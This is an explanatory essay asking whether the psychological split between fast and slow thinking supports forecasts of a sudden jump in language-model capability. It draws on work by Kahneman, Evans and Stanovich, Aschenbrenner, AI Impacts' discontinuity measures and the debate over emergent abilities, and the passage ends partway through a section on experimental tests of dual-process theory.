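# Is the fast and slow thinking split a sound basis for forecasting AI capability jumps?

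## Fast and slow thinking, and how a language model answers

Dual-process theories in psychology hold that human thinking comes in two kinds, one fast and automatic, the other slow and effortful. AI researchers have borrowed this division to describe language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which can either answer a question at once or write out their working first. Some forecasters reason that if language models had only the fast kind of thinking, and human achievement rests on the slow kind, then adding the slow kind should make the models' abilities jump.

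### Two kinds of thinking

The modern theories go back to the 1970s and a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, D, 3 and 7, and people must choose which to turn over to test the rule that a card with an A on one side has a 3 on the other. The right choice is A and 7, because only a card with an A and no 3 could break the rule. Most people pick A and 3, or A alone. Evans (2008), in *Dual-Processing Accounts of Reasoning, Judgment, and Social Cognition*, recounts how Wason and Evans interpreted such choices in 1975. People favoured the cards mentioned in the rule, showed no awareness of doing so, and explained their picks as attempts to prove the rule true or false. Wason and Evans inferred that an unconscious process had made the choice and that conscious reasoning had justified it afterwards. The title of their paper was the first to use the term "dual process" in research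 on reasoning.

Two decades later, Steven Sloman divided reasoning somewhat differently in *The empirical case for two systems of reasoning* (1996). His associative system relies on similarity and on what tends to occur together in time, while his rule-based system works on symbols with logical content. Both can work on the same problem and reach different answers, which is why a person can know that a conclusion is wrong and still feel inclined to believe it.

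By the end of the 1990s, psychologists were using a dozen pairs of terms for two kinds of thinking, including heuristic and analytic, implicit and explicit, and experiential and rational. Stanovich and West (2000), in *Individual differences in reasoning*, listed the pairs in a table and gave its two columns deliberately neutral names, System 1 and System 2. Keith Stanovich had already used these names in a 1999 book. Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) brought them to the general public. In the opening chapter, excerpted in Scientific American as *Of 2 Minds*, Kahneman credits Stanovich and West with the terms. He describes System 1 as quick, automatic and nearly effortless, with no sense of voluntary control, and System 2 as directing attention to mental work that demands effort.

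Kahneman's example of slow thinking is working out 17 × 24. Few people see the answer at once, though most can tell that 123 and 12,609 are both wrong. They have to multiply 17 by 20 to get 340, remember that while they multiply 17 by 4 to get 68, and then add the two to get 408. Their pupils widen while they work, and it would be unsafe to try it while turning left into heavy traffic. Fast thinking, which Kahneman calls System 1, includes answering 2 + 2, reading a billboard and hearing hostility in a voice. It also includes a chess master finding a strong move, because long practice can make a skill automatic.

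Evans and other reviewers have collected the features that authors ascribe to each kind. The usual list runs as follows.

| System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|
| Fast | Slow |
| Automatic | Controlled |
| Effortless | Effortful |
| Associative | Rule-based |
| Many things in parallel | One step after another |
| Needs no working memory | Needs working memory |

Working memory is the small mental store that holds the 340 while a person works out the 68. Psychologists do not give every row of the table equal weight. In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) make dependence on working memory and the ability to reason about imagined situations part of the definition of slow thinking. They treat speed and most of the other features as typical but not defining. They also dropped the word "system", because it suggests two machines in the head, and went back to the older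 terms Type 1 and Type 2. Kahneman kept the names System 1 and System 2 but called the systems useful fictions. "System 2 calculates products" is shorthand for saying that mental arithmetic is voluntary and takes effort, and it does not explain how anyone does the sum. Other psychologists doubt that human thinking divides in two at all.

### The bat and the ball

The standard illustration of the theory is the bat-and-ball problem. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

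The answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. Kahneman and Shane Frederick, quoted in *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018), say this is because $1.10 splits naturally into a dollar and 10 cents, and 10 cents is a believable price for a ball. But if the ball costs 10 cents and the bat a dollar, the bat costs only 90 cents more than the ball, not a dollar more. If the ball costs *b* dollars, the bat costs *b* + 1.00, and together they cost 2*b* + 1.00 = 1.10, so 2*b* is 10 cents and the ball costs 5 cents.

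In *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making*, Frederick (2005) combined the problem with two similar ones to make the Cognitive Reflection Test. In one of these, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days, and the test-taker has to say how long it took to cover half the lake. The answer is 47 days, though 24 springs to mind. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them American students. A third of the participants got no question right, and 17% got all three.

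The theory holds only if the wrong answer comes first, and Frederick had several signs that it does. Some people who answered 5 cents had written 10 cents beside it and crossed it out, and nobody had done the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92% of people would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62%, presumably because they had noticed the trap. People also did much better on a version with no tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel. The algebra is the same, and the bagel costs 12 cents, but 37 cents doesn't split into 13 cents and a plausible price as easily as $1.10 splits into $1 and 10 cents.

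Frederick, Kahneman, Evans and Stanovich all explain such results with what Evans named a "default-interventionist" theory, in which fast thinking produces an answer that stands unless slow thinking intervenes. A person reads the problem and thinks of 10 cents. Kahneman says slow thinking usually adopts such a suggestion with little or no change, so the person writes down 10. If something prompts a check, the person notices the 90-cent difference, holds back the first answer and works out another. When no answer comes to mind, as with 17 × 24, slow thinking starts because there is no default to accept. In Sloman's theory, which Evans calls "parallel-competitive", both kinds of thinking run from the beginning, and the person has to settle any conflict between them.

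On the default-interventionist view, a person may answer wrongly because they never checked their intuitive answer, or because they checked it but didn't know the algebra needed.

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its core is a network of billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, arranged in layers. To produce a token, the model runs all the text so far through the layers once, in order, which is called a forward pass. The pass produces a probability for every token that could come next, and the program picks one, usually a likely one. The model then appends the new token to its sequence and uses the longer sequence to generate the next, as *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) describes. An answer of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 forward passes.

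Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, writes this as a product of probabilities. For a question *x* and an answer of three tokens,

p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂).

The model computes each factor in one forward pass. Each factor depends on the tokens before it, so a token the model has already written can change everything that follows.

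Developers set the parameters by training the network to predict each next token in an enormous quantity of text. After each prediction, they adjust the parameters slightly to make the actual next token more probable. Training compute is the computation used in this process. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the largest training runs probably passed 10²⁶ arithmetic operations in 2025. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model, and it grows with the number of tokens the model writes.

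Training fixes the parameters, and the design of the network fixes the number of layers. Almost all current language models are transformers, and a standard transformer with 80 layers puts every token through all 80, whether the question is the capital of France or the price of the ball. A longer text requires more arithmetic within each layer, because the network processes more tokens, but this extra work happens in parallel, so the number of steps that must follow one another stays at 80. For this reason *Ceiling of a Task* (2026) models a forward pass as a circuit of constant depth, meaning that the chain of operations from input to output does not lengthen with the problem. One exception is the "looped" transformer, which sends each token through the same block of layers several times, so its designers can increase the number of steps per token.

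### Ways of spending more computation on an answer

If someone gives a model the bat-and-ball problem and asks for only the price, the model answers immediately, without writing any intermediate steps. Any subtracting and halving it does must happen within the 80 layers that produce the first token of the price.

The model can also write a chain of thought, which *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026) defines as explicit intermediate steps that come before the final answer. It might write that the ball costs *b*, that the bat costs *b* plus a dollar, and that twice *b* is ten cents. Each line becomes part of the text that the next forward pass reads, so the network can take "twice *b* is ten cents" as given and only has to halve ten cents. If the working takes 60 tokens, the model produces the price on the 61st pass, after up to 61 × 80 = 4,880 sequential layers, compared with 80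 for the immediate answer. According to *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025), a chain of thought helps because it adds sequential steps, while the depth of a single pass is bounded. Users first obtained such chains by asking for them or by including worked examples in the question.

Another way to use the computation is to search over candidate answers. The program has the model produce several answers, or several possible next steps, and picks the best by majority vote or with a scoring program. Twenty attempts at the bat-and-ball problem use about twenty times as much computation as one, but they can run at the same time, so search need not take longer than a single attempt.

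A reasoning model writes long chains of thought without being asked because its developers trained it to, mostly by reinforcement learning. The model tries tasks, a scorer grades its attempts, and the training program adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. For the bat and ball problem, a simple rule could award a point for a final answer of 5 cents and nothing for 10. Chains of thought that tend to end in 5 would then become more probable, without anyone specifying the steps. The best-known early reasoning models are OpenAI's o1, from 2024, and DeepSeek's R1, from 2025. *Learning Deliberately, Acting Intuitively* (2025) credits o1 with establishing longer reasoning at the time of use as a way to improve results, and describes R1's training as reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards like the one above.

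### Why the two seemed to match

Researchers who apply these psychological terms to machines define them differently. Roitman calls every ordinary language model a "System 2 machine" because it writes one token after another, and reserves "System 1" for models that return a decision in one or a few passes, such as a spam filter. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) counts even the short chains of thought of GPT-4o, a non-reasoning model from OpenAI, as fast thinking, and only the long chains of o1 and R1 as slow thinking.

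The more common mapping treats an immediate answer as fast thinking and an answer with written-out steps as slow thinking. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that answers without step-by-step methods as thinking fast, and describes the step-by-step methods as deliberate slow thinking. The survey *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) makes nearly the same distinction and cites Kahneman, as well as Stanovich and West, for it.

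A language model's immediate answer resembles fast thinking. It arrives in a token or two with no visible steps, much as 10 cents comes to a person's mind. A chain of thought is more like slow thinking. It takes longer, goes through the problem in order, and leaves intermediate results in the text for later steps to use, as a person doing 17 × 24 keeps hold of the 340. Early models also made the human mistake. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, often answered that the ball costs 10 cents. Experiments are needed to show how deep the likeness goes, but one difference is already apparent. People move between the two kinds of thinking as a situation demands, while *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) points out that language models do not switch by themselves in the same way.

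## The argument for a jump, and what would count as one

If an immediate answer corresponds to fast thinking and a chain of thought to slow thinking, forecasters can use the analogy to predict a jump in AI capability. The argument has five premises.

1. Human thinking comes in two kinds, fast and slow.
2. The slow kind accounts for the achievements that fast thinking cannot reach, such as proofs, scientific theories and large pieces of software.
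3. A language model that answers immediately has only the fast kind.
4. A chain of thought, a search over candidate answers, or training to reason gives the model the slow kind.
5. The slow kind arrives nearly all at once, and not by degrees.

Conclusion: the abilities of language models will jump.

Premises 1 to 4 compare a model with no slow thinking to a model with all of it, and imply that the second can do far more. They don't cover how long developers take to get from one to the other, so the conclusion does not follow without premise 5. Suppose models have been gaining 10 points a year on some scale, and slow thinking is worth 40 points in all. If a single release adds the 40 points, the curve jumps. If the 40 points arrive over four years, models gain 20 points a year during that time, and the curve gets steeper but doesn't jump. If developers have been adding slow thinking a little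 at a time since the record began, the 10 points a year already include its effect, and the curve doesn't get steeper.

Evidence against premise 1 would remove one reason to expect a jump, but a jump could still happen for other reasons. Suppose human thinking varies along one continuous scale, with no boundary between two kinds. A chain of thought would still give a model extra sequential steps, and developers might still discover, within a year, how to get better answers from thousands of tokens of reasoning. Some proposed jumps don't involve psychology at all. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a "retrieval problem" that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty unless it has a minimum number of layers. A developer who builds deeper and deeper networks will see only failures until one has enough layers.

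### Why slow thinking might arrive all at once

Premise 5 resembles older arguments about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the mental work people do. AI Impacts, a research project on how AI might develop, collected several of them in *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*. The closest is the "one algorithm" argument, which says that if intelligence is simple, inventors might find it in a few steps, perhaps one, and each would bring enormous progress. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress* quotes a similar thought from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI. Humans share 95% of their DNA with chimpanzees but can do vastly more, which "lightly suggests" to Yudkowsky that a mind becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added", and in Premise 5 that gear is slow thinking.

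AI Impacts finds both arguments weak. People have invented many simple things, and few of those inventions caused a sudden leap in anything. Evolution was not selecting for mathematics or software, so a sudden gain in such skills between chimpanzees and humans is weak evidence of what will happen when developers work on those skills directly. AI Impacts also argues that if there is a cheap way to get outsized gains from computer hardware, developers should already have made some of those gains, unless the opportunity appeared suddenly. The same argument applies equally well to slow thinking.

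One can even accept premise 4 and expect smoother progress. *CoT scaling implies slower takeoff speeds* ("CoT" is short for chain of thought) argues that inference compute can substitute for training compute. A developer can preview the abilities of a model trained with 100 times the compute by giving the current model 100 times the inference compute, so each new model is less of a surprise. One commenter objected that no amount of inference compute would let GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, solve problems from the AIME, a hard mathematics exam for American school students. Another replied that nobody had trained GPT-2 to use a chain of thought. If the objection is right, the preview works only between models that are already fairly close in ability.

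### Aschenbrenner's version

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the fullest statement of the argument in June 2024, a few months before o1 appeared. *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness*, asks the reader to imagine having to answer a hard mathematics problem with the first thing that comes to mind. Most people would fail at all but the simplest problems, yet until recently people used language models this way. Chain-of-thought prompting removed this limitation for short problems. Aschenbrenner uses the term "unhobbling" for a small change like this that lets a model use an ability it already has.

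He thought most of the handicap remained. GPT-4 could make good use of a few hundred tokens, which is equivalent to a few minutes of human thought if each token is like a word of a person's inner monologue. He then asked what a model could do with more, assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute and works 40 hours a week.

| Tokens of thought | A person working for | Increase over 2024 |
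|---|---|---|
| Hundreds | A few minutes | None (ChatGPT at the time) |
| Thousands | Half an hour | 10 times |
| Tens of thousands | Half a workday | 100 times |
| Hundreds of thousands | A workweek | 1,000 times |
| Millions | Several months | 10,000 times |

The arithmetic is sound. At 100 tokens a minute, a 40-hour week comes to 240,000 tokens, and a million tokens take a little over four weeks. Aschenbrenner points out that a scientist who could think about a problem for only five minutes would make no breakthroughs, and that a programmer who could write only one function on request would be of little use. He argues that letting a model work for the equivalent of months would bring "an insane jump in capability", even if the quality of each token did not improve.

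Models could not move up the table in 2024 because after a while they went off track or got stuck. Aschenbrenner blames the training data, since the internet holds very few records of everything a person thought during a month on one project. He calls the missing skill a "System II outer loop", meaning the planning, checking and correcting that keep a long piece of work on course. He compares it to driving. A driver is on autopilot most of the time, which is what models "mostly do", but may ask a passenger to stop talking at a complicated construction zone in order to work out where to go.

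This covers premises 1 to 4. He supports premise 5 by suggesting that the loop might take little work to build. "Perhaps a small amount" of reinforcement learning would teach a model to notice its errors, make plans and search among solutions, because it already has most of the raw abilities. *On Dwarkesh's Podcast with Leopold Aschenbrenner*, a summary of an interview from the same month, gives his reason, which is that training on text has already given the model rich representations of the world. He writes "might" and "perhaps" throughout the passage, and elsewhere allows that unhobbling may not go so far and may produce expert chatbots instead of expert coworkers.

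The table doesn't depend on there being two kinds of thinking. Its rows differ in how long the thinking lasts, and half an hour of thought may be the same kind of thinking as five minutes. The table also has three rows between the bottom and the top. "Insane jump" refers to the difference between hundreds of tokens and millions, but if models gained a factor of ten each year, they would take four years to cover it and would pass through every row on the way. To predict a sudden jump from the table, a forecaster also has to assume that the outer loop works for months of thought as soon as it works for hours.

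Most of the chapter makes a different argument that doesn't use the split. Aschenbrenner counts orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimates that the compute used to train leading models grows by about half an order of magnitude a year, and that better algorithms add about as much again. Over the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, the two together added 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude and took models from roughly the level of a preschooler to that of a bright high-school student. He expects about five more by the end of 2027, and with them another advance of the same size. This forecast relies only on "straight lines on a graph". He left unhobbling off his graph of the trend because it was hard to put on the same scale, and added it to the forecast as a separate source of "step-changes".

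The forecast from trends and the forecast from the split can fail separately. If AI reached the capabilities Aschenbrenner predicts by 2027 through bigger training runs alone, that would not support premises 1 to 5. If the outer loop worked immediately but training runs stalled, the split would have been a better guide than the trend. The two forecasts are easy to confuse because Aschenbrenner also uses "jump" for the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which took four years and, by his own account, followed the trend.

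### Four things that people call a jump

A level shift is a one-time step above the earlier trend, after which progress continues at about the old pace from the higher level. In the example above, the single release worth 40 points is a level shift. If reasoning models caused one, they would have put AI some years ahead of the earlier trend without making later models improve any faster.

A slope change is a lasting change in the rate of progress. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies updated until 2020, includes a clear example, the printing press. The number of books produced in western Europe doubled every 104 years before the press and every 43 years soon after it. One event can bring both a step and a slope change. In 1956 a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, set an airspeed record 19 years ahead of the trend, and the average yearly gain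 rose from 16 to 129 miles per hour.

Rapid progress doesn't count as a jump if it is continuous. The researcher Tom Davidson has forecast that AI will take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. *Davidson on takeoff speeds* compares this to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is only slightly higher than the point a millimetre away.

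In the third case, steady progress crosses a threshold on one task. Boats may improve a little every decade until one year a boat reaches the next island. The number of islands within reach then goes from none to one, even though boats did not suddenly improve. Such events are common and easy to identify afterwards. AI Impacts excludes a related case from its count, that of a measure that starts from zero, because the first item of any new kind is infinitely far ahead of a trend that has stayed at zero.

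People also speak of a jump when economic use of AI surges. Aschenbrenner expects such a surge, which he calls a "sonic boom". Companies need time to rearrange their work around a half-capable model, whereas a model that behaves like a remote employee could start with little preparation. Many companies may have skipped the half-capable models by the time the more capable ones exist, and AI's economic value would then rise more abruptly than its abilities. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason, which is that while AI drives only a small part of the economy, even rapid progress in AI has little effect on the economy as a whole.

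AI Impacts offers an argument against sudden gains in value for money. Suppose guns now fire at 100 metres a second, and one that fired at 500 would be worth a hundred times as much as one slightly slower. Manufacturers will then spend up to nearly a hundred times as much to build the faster gun. Its speed jumps, but the buyer pays so much more that value for money hardly changes. Nuclear weapons may be a real example. They were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy released per weight of explosive, but on the weak evidence available they were not clearly better value than ordinary explosives. The argument assumes that manufacturers know about the threshold in advance. Aschenbrenner claims that few people had noticed the threshold he describes, and that crossing it would cost little.

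The five premises are about ability, so the speed of adoption can neither confirm nor refute them. They imply a level shift, and perhaps also a slope change if developers can keep improving slow thinking after it arrives.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts measures a discontinuity by how many years early the progress came. AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* gives an example. A quantity has been growing by 2 units a year, and the last record, five years ago, was 600. A new invention takes it to 800. The 200 extra units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, and five years have gone by, so

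discontinuity = (800 − 600) / 2 − 5 = 95 years.

The project calls a discontinuity of 10 to 100 years moderate and one of 100 years or more large. It calls a discontinuity robust if a researcher judges that the earlier trend was regular enough for the new point to be a clear departure from it. Because the project subtracts elapsed time, the discontinuity is zero if nothing happens for a century and then a century's worth of expected progress comes at once.

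AI Impacts examined 38 trends. Twenty had at least one discontinuity of ten years or more, and 12 had one that was both large and robust. AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so it treats these shares as a loose upper limit for technology in general. Only 1.4% of new data points were large, robust discontinuities. Neither of the two AI trends had a discontinuity of even ten years. In the ratings of the best chess programs from 1984 to 2018, the sharpest rise AI Impacts points to, in 2007, was worth a little over five years. AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network often credited with starting the deep learning boom, was less than ten years ahead of the previous two years' competition results.

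Ten years is too high a bar for language models. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so in the middle of 2024 a ten-year discontinuity would have been about twice as long as the whole record. Aschenbrenner guesses that the climb from hundreds to millions of tokens might be worth three orders of magnitude of training compute, and his trend for base models is about one order of magnitude a year, so his "insane jump" comes to about three years of progress. If a single model delivered that within a year, it would be a dramatic level shift by the standards of the field. If developers took three years over it, models would advance at twice the old rate, and each new model in a yearly record would be only one extra year ahead. AI Impacts handles such cases by starting a new trend at the third point, once two points in a row have come in early. Whether the same three orders of magnitude make a jump or a slope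 change therefore depends only on premise 5.

The size of a discontinuity also depends on the curve fitted to the earlier points. The SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship far larger than any before it, was about 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, which bends upwards more sharply. The choice of curve can matter just as much when there are only five years of language models to fit it to.

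### How a metric can create or hide a jump

Suppose a model completes a 20-step task only if it gets every step right. If it gets each step right with probability *p*, and mistakes are independent, it completes the task with probability *p*²⁰.

| Accuracy per step | Steps right, on average | Whole task right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 16 of 20 | about 1% |
| 0.90 | 18 of 20 | about 12% |
| 0.98 | 19.6 of 20 | about 67% |

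The improvement looks modest when measured in correct steps, which rise from 16 to 19.6, but in finished tasks, it takes the model from useless to useful. A small test exaggerates the effect. On 50 such tasks, a model with 0.80 accuracy per step will more often than not finish none, so it will seem to have no ability at all.

Progress can also be hard to see on the same metric. A model that raises its per-step accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 becomes about 12,000 times more likely to finish the task, but its chance only rises from roughly one in a million to one in a hundred, so both results look close to zero on a graph. A model with a per-step accuracy of 0.998 already finishes 96% of tasks, so even a tenfold cut in its errors adds less than four percentage points.

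A modest ability to check its work through slow thinking can cause a jump in a model's task success without a sudden change in any one skill. If a model that gets 90% of its steps right learns to notice and repair half its mistakes, its accuracy per step rises to 95% and its success on a 20-step task triples from 12% to 36%. These figures illustrate the mechanism but do not predict how any particular model will perform, since real mistakes are not independent and one misreading can spoil every later step.

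Researchers have argued over this mechanism since 2022, but about larger models rather than slow thinking. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large ones have it, so that extrapolating from the small ones would not have predicted it. One example was a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 models' scores stayed near zero across several orders of magnitude of training compute, then rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. The scores of Google's LaMDA models did the same at 68 billion.

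Chain-of-thought prompting was also on their list. It beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ operations or more. This gives premise 5 some support, because an opportunity can appear suddenly when a technique that does nothing for small models starts to help models that reach a certain size. But the threshold also ties slow thinking to the ordinary growth of models, which a forecaster who extrapolates the trend already counts.

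Another of their cases is a reason for caution about premise 3. Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the network's design or training method might be at fault, and proposed a network that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM model later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without any such redesign. A larger model of the same kind was enough, although GPT-3's chance-level score had looked like a sign that some kind of processing was missing.

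In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the metric was producing the sudden rises. They start from the observation that a model's average error in predicting the next token falls smoothly as the number of parameters *N* grows. The probability of getting a single token right can then take the form

p(N) = exp(−(N/c)^α), with c above zero and α below zero,

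which rises smoothly towards 1. If an answer has *L* tokens and the scorer gives a point only when all of them are right, the score is about *p*(*N*) to the power *L*, as with the 20 steps. If the scorer counts wrong tokens instead, the expected number is about *L* × (1 − *p*(*N*)), which falls without any sudden drop.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on the GPT-3 family with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The models improved abruptly when their answers were scored all or nothing, but smoothly when the same answers were scored by how many digits had to change to correct them. With more test problems, they also found that even the smallest models did better than chance, which the original tests were too small to detect. In BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the emergent abilities that Wei had identified appeared under just two metrics, one that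 gives credit only for an exact match and one that gives credit only when the model ranks the right option first.

Wei and colleagues had already warned in their 2022 paper that exact matching can make steady gains look like emergence. But they called this an incomplete explanation, because some classification tasks with no long answers also showed sudden rises. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* reports Wei as adding that only the right answer matters in arithmetic. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) supports this for a word-unscrambling task, where the partial-credit score tracks the number of exact answers too poorly to be of much use for predicting them.

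Later experiments found rises that remain when the metric changes. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracks models through training on two broad multiple-choice exams. Scores stayed flat until the models' error in predicting text fell below a certain level, and then improved. The same bend appeared in a continuous measure, the probability the models gave to the right option. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that differ only in their random starting point. Some runs improve steadily with size and others suddenly, and the results fall into clusters even on continuous measures. On this account, each run either learns the skill or doesn't, and the chance of learning it grows smoothly with size, so an individual model can jump while the average over many models rises gradually. Because large runs are expensive,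 the paper's evidence comes from toy models and from large models that the researchers had partly reset.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* still described the suddenness as contested in October 2026. For a company that needs all 20 steps done, the rise from 1% to 67% in finished tasks is real. But the rise is not evidence that the model has acquired a new kind of thinking, because a slow gain in accuracy per step would have produced it too. Aschenbrenner himself cites Schaeffer and colleagues to support the claim that progress on most tasks looks regular once researchers choose the right metric.

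Broader measures have a similar problem. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that AI has no equivalent of degrees Celsius, where each extra degree is the same increase in temperature. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen in a fairly straight line. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Time horizons have risen along a steepening curve. Lewis thinks the two graphs show essentially the same progress on different vertical scales. If equal steps in time horizon were equal steps in ability, the advance from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before Opus 4.5.

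Measuring jumps in years of progress, as AI Impacts does, removes some of this difficulty. If the index has been rising by a steady number of points a year and the time horizon has been doubling at a steady rate, a model can be two years ahead of trend on both, even though one graph shows a small rise and the other a steep one. This method doesn't help when the earlier trend is unclear, as with the *Great Eastern*, or when the benchmarks change. To test the argument's conclusion, a researcher would fit a trend to models from before the reasoning models, state how many years ahead of it the reasoning models were, and check whether the pace changed afterwards. They would do this on several measures, including some that give partial credit.

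## Whether human thinking divides into two kinds

Psychologists dispute both premises that the argument takes from psychology. Critics of premise 1, that human thinking comes in two kinds, say that the features attributed to each kind do not consistently occur together. Experimenters have challenged premise 2, that slow thinking accounts for what fast thinking cannot do, by finding that people often answer a trick question correctly before they have had time to think slowly.

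### Whether the features go together

If the usual two-column list of features describes two kinds of thinking, the features in each column should occur together, so that a fast process is also automatic and associative. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul objected in 2009 that they do not always occur together. In 2011, Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out that six either-or features can combine in 2⁶ = 64 ways. If all six line up into two kinds of thinking, 62 of those combinations should never occur.

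Examples of thinking that mixes features of the two kinds are easy to find. A skilled typist means to write a word but isn't aware of choosing a finger for each letter, so the movements are intentional but unconscious. A driver who passes a billboard is conscious of the words without having meant to read them. Even the standard example of fast thinking, the bat-and-ball problem, is mixed. People who say that the ball costs 10 cents answer quickly, but they often know that they got there by subtracting a dollar from $1.10.

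David Melnikoff and John Bargh went furthest, in a 2018 article whose argument they summarise in *The Insidious Number Two*. They considered four features of a mental process, which are whether it is conscious, intentional, controllable and efficient (takes little attention). They argue that nobody has shown that these features correlate, and that there are good reasons to think they don't at all. They also find the features themselves incoherent and want psychologists to give up the division into two kinds.

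Evans and Stanovich had replied to the earlier critics in 2013, conceding most of the facts but rejecting the conclusion. They call the 64 combinations a straw man, because they know of no theorist who claimed that the features always occur together, and they doubt that any theory in psychology could meet that standard. They argue that a theory can separate two kinds of thinking with only one property that every case of one kind has and every case of the other lacks. The other features can correlate with that property to varying degrees.

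Some dual-process theorists define fast thinking by its autonomy. An autonomous process runs whenever its trigger appears and doesn't need working memory or higher-level control. Slow thinking uses working memory for what Stanovich calls "cognitive decoupling", keeping a supposition separate from what one believes. For example, someone planning a journey in case a bridge is closed has to work out the consequences without coming to believe that the bridge is closed.

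In this reply, Evans and Stanovich drop much of the old list. Both kinds of thinking can have conscious and unconscious aspects. Being "rule-based" doesn't distinguish slow thinking either, because any automatic process that a computer can model follows rules in some sense. Slow thinking can also be wrong, and fast thinking can be right. They say that fast thinking does well in "benign" surroundings, where a person has had long practice with the cues and nobody is trying to exploit them. It does badly in "hostile" ones, such as a supermarket whose owners have arranged the shelves to make people spend more.

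Some critics had also pointed out that people differ by degrees in how they think, for example in how willing they are to make a mental effort. Evans and Stanovich answer that these are differences in the style of slow thinking, which they call modes. A person can work through a sum with more or less care, but either way that differs from not working through it at all.

Both men and three other psychologists replied to Melnikoff and Bargh in *The Mythical Dual-Process Typology* (Pennycook, De Neys and colleagues, 2018). They argued that the critics had attacked assumptions that current theorists explicitly reject, and that a dual-process theory could rest on a single dichotomy. Melnikoff and Bargh responded that a defining feature that correlates with nothing else predicts nothing, so it cannot be a theory on its own. They also quoted recent passages in which the same theorists describe one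 kind of thinking as fast and undemanding and the other as slow and effortful, as the old list does.

Melnikoff and Bargh are right that a bare dichotomy is useless, but the idea that slow thinking depends on working memory does yield predictions. If an experimenter fills people's working memory with another task, slow thinking should suffer and fast thinking should not. Psychologists have tested this with "belief bias", the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. For example, one invalid argument says that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. In experiments from 1983 that Evans and Stanovich summarise, people accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, but only 56% of valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions, such as "some vitamin tablets are not nutritional".

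When later experimenters hurried people or gave them something to memorise, logic influenced the answers less and belief influenced them more. If these conditions had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more often, and both influences should have shrunk.

Evidence from intelligence tests is similar. People with higher scores resist belief bias better, though in one study they did so only when told to reason logically. On Wason's card problem, the link between ability and performance largely disappears when the cards have certain realistic contents. Evans and Stanovich attribute this to everyday cues that lead people to the answer without much effort.

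A narrower theory is still defensible after this exchange. It divides thinking by whether it uses working memory, and several other features tend to fall on one side or the other. The theory doesn't support inferring that a process with one feature has all the others on the same side, though many readers infer this from a two-column table. If thinking is slow and goes one step at a time, that is some evidence that it uses working memory, but it doesn't show that the thinking is under control, follows explicit rules or is likely to be right.

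### Whether a right answer needs slow thinking

The default-interventionist theory predicts that, on a problem with a tempting wrong answer, people think of the wrong answer first, and those who end up right get there by correcting it. Until about 2010 the evidence for this order was indirect. Right answers take longer than wrong ones, but someone who takes longer may have worked out the answer without ever considering the tempting one. Frederick had seen 10 cents crossed out in the margins of his tests, but he didn't report how often.

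Valerie Thompson and colleagues devised a more direct method in 2011. Participants see a problem and give the first answer that comes to mind. They then see the problem again and take as long as they like to give a final answer. The method is limited because some people may think slowly before their first answer, despite the instructions.

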